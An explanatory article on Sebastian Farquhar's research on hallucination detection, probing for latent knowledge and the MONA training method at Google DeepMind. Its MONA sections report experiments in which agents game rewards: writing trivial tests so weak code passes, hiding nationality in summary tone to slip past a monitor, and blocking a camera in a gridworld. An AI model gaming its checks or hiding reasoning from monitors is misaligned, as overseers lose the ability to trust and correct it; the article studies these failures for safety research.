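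A biography makes many claims at once, so the method needs extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who were notable enough for Wikipedia but little covered elsewhere, then split the texts into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. The method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true, although P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims. Most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions. Each claim required 18 new answers, so checking one paragraph, with about seven claims, took nearly 130.

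### Errors that repeat

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the semantic entropy is then 0, as low as for a fact it has learned correctly. Farquhar and his co-authors acknowledged this from the start, and said the method would also miss other failures, including faulty reasoning and deliberate deception. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures are those in which a system is "confident and systematic". Meanwhile, at DeepMind, he was studying the related problem of how to detect knowledge that a model has learned but that is missing from its answers.

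Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the size of this gap. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and had the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied. The table shows the detectors' scores on trivia questions. The probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, using questions from the same dataset with known answers.

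| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors | Probe, repeated errors | Probe with a second model, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy does no better than chance at detecting repeated errors. This is almost true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation in meaning. The frequency of these errors is more worrying. In the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, up to 72 billion weights, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If that continues, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

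Different models tend to repeat different mistakes, as the last column of the table shows. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. So, as a remedy, Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer into a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal activity.

Their results also weaken the 2024 case against trained classifiers. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still beat semantic entropy on varying errors in five of eight comparisons, and on repeated errors in all eight. But they used only two datasets, both of short factual questions, so the probe did not have to generalise far.

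A broader and more recent comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), tested semantic entropy and 15 other detectors with the same procedure on 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code and software tool use. How well a detector worked depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best achievable score but did not guarantee an improvement. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as results for the models of the time on short factual questions, and they don't show that semantic entropy is the best detector now.

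It has had many successors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes methods that replace strict groups with degrees of similarity, estimate how many meanings the sample missed, or compare answers across models. Errors that a model makes consistently and confidently were still hard to identify.

### Cost and the judgement of meaning

OATML put the total cost of semantic entropy at roughly ten times that of a single answer. Most of this comes from generating the answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs to compare, but each new answer only needs comparing with one member of each existing group, so nine comparisons are enough if all ten agree. OATML argued that reliability is often worth a few extra pennies per query. That is a good argument for medical or legal questions, but ten times the computation is a serious obstacle for a chatbot with many millions of users.

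Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed almost all of the extra computation. Kossen and Gal had both worked on the *Nature* paper, but Farquhar was not an author of this one. The group computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions, labelled each result high or low, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity. The trained classifier needs only one answer from the model, and it can make a fair prediction even before the model has written anything. Training requires no answer key, because the labels come from variation in the model's own answers.

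These probes scored between 2 and 11 points higher (out of 100) than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers when tested on kinds of question that were not in the training data. On familiar kinds, the two types performed about equally well. The new probes did not perform as well as full semantic entropy, and they need access to a model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack. They presumably also miss errors that a model repeats consistently, because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, which is low for such errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions later probes that check long texts and also need less computation than repeated sampling.

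The method also depends on a second model to decide which answers mean the same. In one case that model treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which organ encephalitis inflames. In another it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so a correct answer was flagged as a likely confabulation. OATML replied that comparing two answers is much easier for a model than answering the original question, and advised users to check examples from their own field. The evidence mostly supports this. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, their small comparison model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on the passage questions. But the right grouping depends on what the user wants to know and how precise the answer needs to be.

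A more theoretical objection is that semantic entropy does not separate a model's lack of knowledge from real variety in the possible answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure "without proper theoretical grounding", and derives it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from such variety. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect a lack of knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. A model asked to name any French city could give ten different correct answers and get the maximum score. The *Nature* experiments largely avoided this problem by using questions with fixed reference answers. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) adds that a high score does not show why a model is uncertain, so it gives a developer little idea of what to repair.

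Farquhar also worked with Kuhn and Gal on ambiguous questions, one source of such variety. Their CLAM system, listed on the University of Oxford profile, prompts a language model to recognise when a question is ambiguous and ask the user what they meant before answering.

### Do multilingual models reason in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, decoded the intermediate layers of four open models and found that nouns and verbs often appeared there in English before the model produced them in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. For Mandarin, this happened with 41% of words in Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71% in Gemma, which was trained mainly on English. Steering a model towards a topic by adjusting its internal activity also worked best when the adjustments were computed from English text. This is stronger evidence than the decoding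 alone, though both tests concern the choice of words more than whole chains of reasoning.

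## Alignment research at Google DeepMind, from 2022

Farquhar joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2022, according to the later University of Oxford profile. His present job title is uncertain. As of 17 December 2025, an undated profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had "Research Scientist" in its heading and "Senior Research Scientist" in its text. The latest evidence is two posts from July 2026 on the blog of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, which Farquhar wrote with the team's leader, Rohin Shah. They show that he was still on the team but don't give his title.

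In his MATS profile, Farquhar describes his main professional goal as "to reduce the expected harm of catastrophically bad outcomes from AGI". Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say that the team concentrates on systems much more capable than today's, and that they think it does so more than the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. They admit that this focus has probably made the team late to some useful work on present systems. In a December 2025 interview, Shah told Robert Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and that the bigger challenge was getting safety work implemented inside a company with competing priorities.

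*Discovering Agents* (2022), which Farquhar wrote with Zachary Kenton and four others, defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), led by Toby Shevlane with Farquhar as second author, argues that developers should test models both for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), with Farquhar among its many authors, sets out the team's overall plan for preventing misuse and misalignment.

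### Looking for what a model knows

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently, even if the model's internal activity contains the right answer. Developers could train a probe on questions with known answers, but they have no labels for questions that only the model can answer.

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity for each. It normalises the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimises the penalty

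(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues hoped that little in a model's activity other than knowledge would fit this pattern.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the answers to any yes-or-no question can satisfy the consistency condition used in contrast-consistent search. Suppose a prompt contains a glowing film review followed by "Alice thinks it is negative", where Alice is a fictional character. The table shows how three possible probes would score.

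| What the probe tracks | "It is positive" | "It is negative" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The probe that tracks Alice does exactly as well as the one that tracks the review. A probe for whether the review contains the word "horse" would do just as well if it gave 1 and 0 when the word was present and 0 and 1 when it was absent. After correcting a small bias in the formula, Farquhar and colleagues also proved that for any existing probe, there is another that tracks an arbitrary feature and has the same penalty.

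These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues expected the result to depend on which feature was most prominent in the model's activity. They tested this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and on two versions of Google's smaller T5, training 50 probes in each setting from different random starting points. For comparison, they used two standard statistical methods that find the main groupings in data without using the rule about probabilities.

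In the simplest test, they ended a random half of the film-review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". With Chinchilla, all three methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the contrast-consistent probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

When the prompts contained Alice's opinion, all the methods mostly predicted that opinion, though the prompts emphasised it heavily by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The instruction-tuned version of T5 was less affected, so Farquhar and colleagues had Alice repeat her view several times. They also acknowledge that, because Alice's opinion and the final answer use the same two words, the probes may have detected whether the words matched rather than what Alice believed. In either case, the probes had not found the model's knowledge about the review.

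A subtler test used a prompt in which Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, without stating her opinion on the example in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The two statistical methods still classified companies accurately, as did the probes on the instruction-tuned T5.

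In their most natural experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distraction and used questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They found that an instruction to read the questions literally and avoid myths made the methods more accurate on Chinchilla, though the effect was less systematic in the other models. They argued that a true detector of knowledge should not depend on such wording.

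These experiments show that the method can fail badly, but not how often it fails on ordinary data, since it worked well on the unmodified film reviews. The claim that the rule about probabilities contributed little to that success has better support, because Scott Emmons had calculated from Burns's results that one of the statistical methods was 97 to 98% as effective without the rule.

Burns had suggested that only a few features would behave like knowledge, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues replied that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that these beliefs may all be as consistent as the model's own. This is a strong reply, although they offer it as a conjecture.

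*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts their point that removing the "yes"/"no" difference may leave another distraction as the most prominent feature. It proposes grouping similar activity patterns and normalising each group separately. This helps with distractions like the banana example but does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

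By July 2026, probes had become practical tools for detecting misuse. Shah and Farquhar report that the team helped build them into the production safeguards for Gemini, Google's family of language models. Developers can label examples of misuse, which nobody can do reliably for what a model privately knows. The team had also moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity into understandable features, after mainly negative results on practical tasks. Shah and Farquhar say an evaluation that holds up against a deceptive model would be hugely important but seems very intractable.

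### Training without credit for later rewards

If nobody can reliably detect bad behaviour, another possibility is to train models so that they don't learn it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a blog post that developers can, in some cases, prevent unintended behaviour that they cannot recognise.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Reward hacking means getting high rewards in ways the designers did not want. A chatbot that flatters users to get better ratings does this in a single step. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an early action might disable a check that would have caught a later one.

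*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", addresses multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar led the team and wrote most of the paper, and Vikrant Varma was technical lead. The other authors were David Lindner, David Elson, Caleb Biddulph, Ian Goodfellow and Shah.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that come after it:

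r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

(Many versions give later rewards less weight.) MONA credits it only with

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's approval, meaning a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model, but must make the judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands why each step helps. It gets no credit for a step that pays off later in a way the overseer did not foresee.

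### An agent that writes its own tests

The main example is a language model that turns a written request into code. It writes ten tests, each an input with its expected output, then writes a program that should pass them. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the first model's tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

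Suppose the task is difficult, and the agent can write either ten varied tests or ten copies of one trivial test. If all the tests are correct, both sets get full marks, which count for 0.1 because the test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose also that the agent's program would pass seven of the varied tests, or all ten copies of the trivial one. Leaving out the length penalty, the credit for writing the tests is then:

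| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes that incentive, but it doesn't encourage varied tests either, since coverage doesn't affect the score. The result therefore probably depends on the model's existing tendencies.

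Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 training problems, keeping another 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve. Both methods used the same rewards and had ten training runs each. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote one that sorted the list. On average the ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither had seen.

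MONA would not stop the agent from writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test, because that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and recommend combining MONA with better oversight of single steps.

### Loans, a camera and an auction

In a second experiment, the same model summarised an application for a $5,000 loan and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality (Welsh applicants accepted, English ones rejected) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best average for an agent that ignores nationality is

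0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about that much and the ordinary agent scored more, although the monitor gave both almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent had hidden nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh woman's finances favourably but said identical figures left an English woman with "very little disposable income".

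The monitor seems not to have caused this concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before their training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden reasoning, but it is weak evidence for the common worry that penalties from a monitor cause models to hide their reasoning.

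A further check tested whether this was a multi-step hack at all. Early in training, the slanted summaries also swayed an untrained copy of the model, so the hack needed little coordination between summary and decision. The agent only later learned a code that it could read better than the untrained copy could.

The third environment is a small grid, usually four squares by four, in which an agent pushes two boxes towards a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. An agent can score almost twice as much by blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both boxes. Agents learned to do this under ordinary training, but delivered only one box when trained with MONA. MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera when its MONA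 training began.

Here the researchers could vary how many future steps the training took into account. Longer horizons led to more hacking. With random errors in the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. The test was favourable to MONA because the researchers calculated the approval from a known, perfect solution, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

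Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents did try to cooperate, sometimes by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit or 0.01 to signal a low one. But they settled into normal competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

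### Lost performance and the overseer's foresight

A MONA agent will generally earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, since it does not optimise total reward. It may also miss good but surprising strategies. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept these drawbacks, but argue that MONA can still exceed human performance. They prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as that expert, because it picks the best next action given how the expert would continue.

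They advise against using MONA on current systems, and instead recommend more monitoring and correcting hacks as they appear. They developed it early because more capable agents may learn to evade the monitors. It is hard to know when to switch, because MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can see. A company would have to accept worse measured results without visible evidence that the switch was necessary.

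The method also relies on the overseer's foresight, and a more accurate forecast can allow reward hacking. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what an untrained copy of the model decided after reading the summary. Hacking returned because the agent learned to sway the copy with its tone. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that the overseer should usually predict an action's value personally, without watching what the agent does next. They note that crude approval was enough in the coding and loan tasks, but those tasks had only two steps.

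MONA training still rewards an agent for misleading the overseer about a single action. Each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. Richard Ngo had argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may still produce a model that plans ahead. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired long-term aims in some other way might still carry one out.

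Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and released the code for the grid experiments. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar still listed MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, but most of the team's oversight work was on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. They did not report using MONA to train Gemini. By then the team had begun working more closely with Gemini's developers, partly because Shah and Farquhar think current models may resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research.
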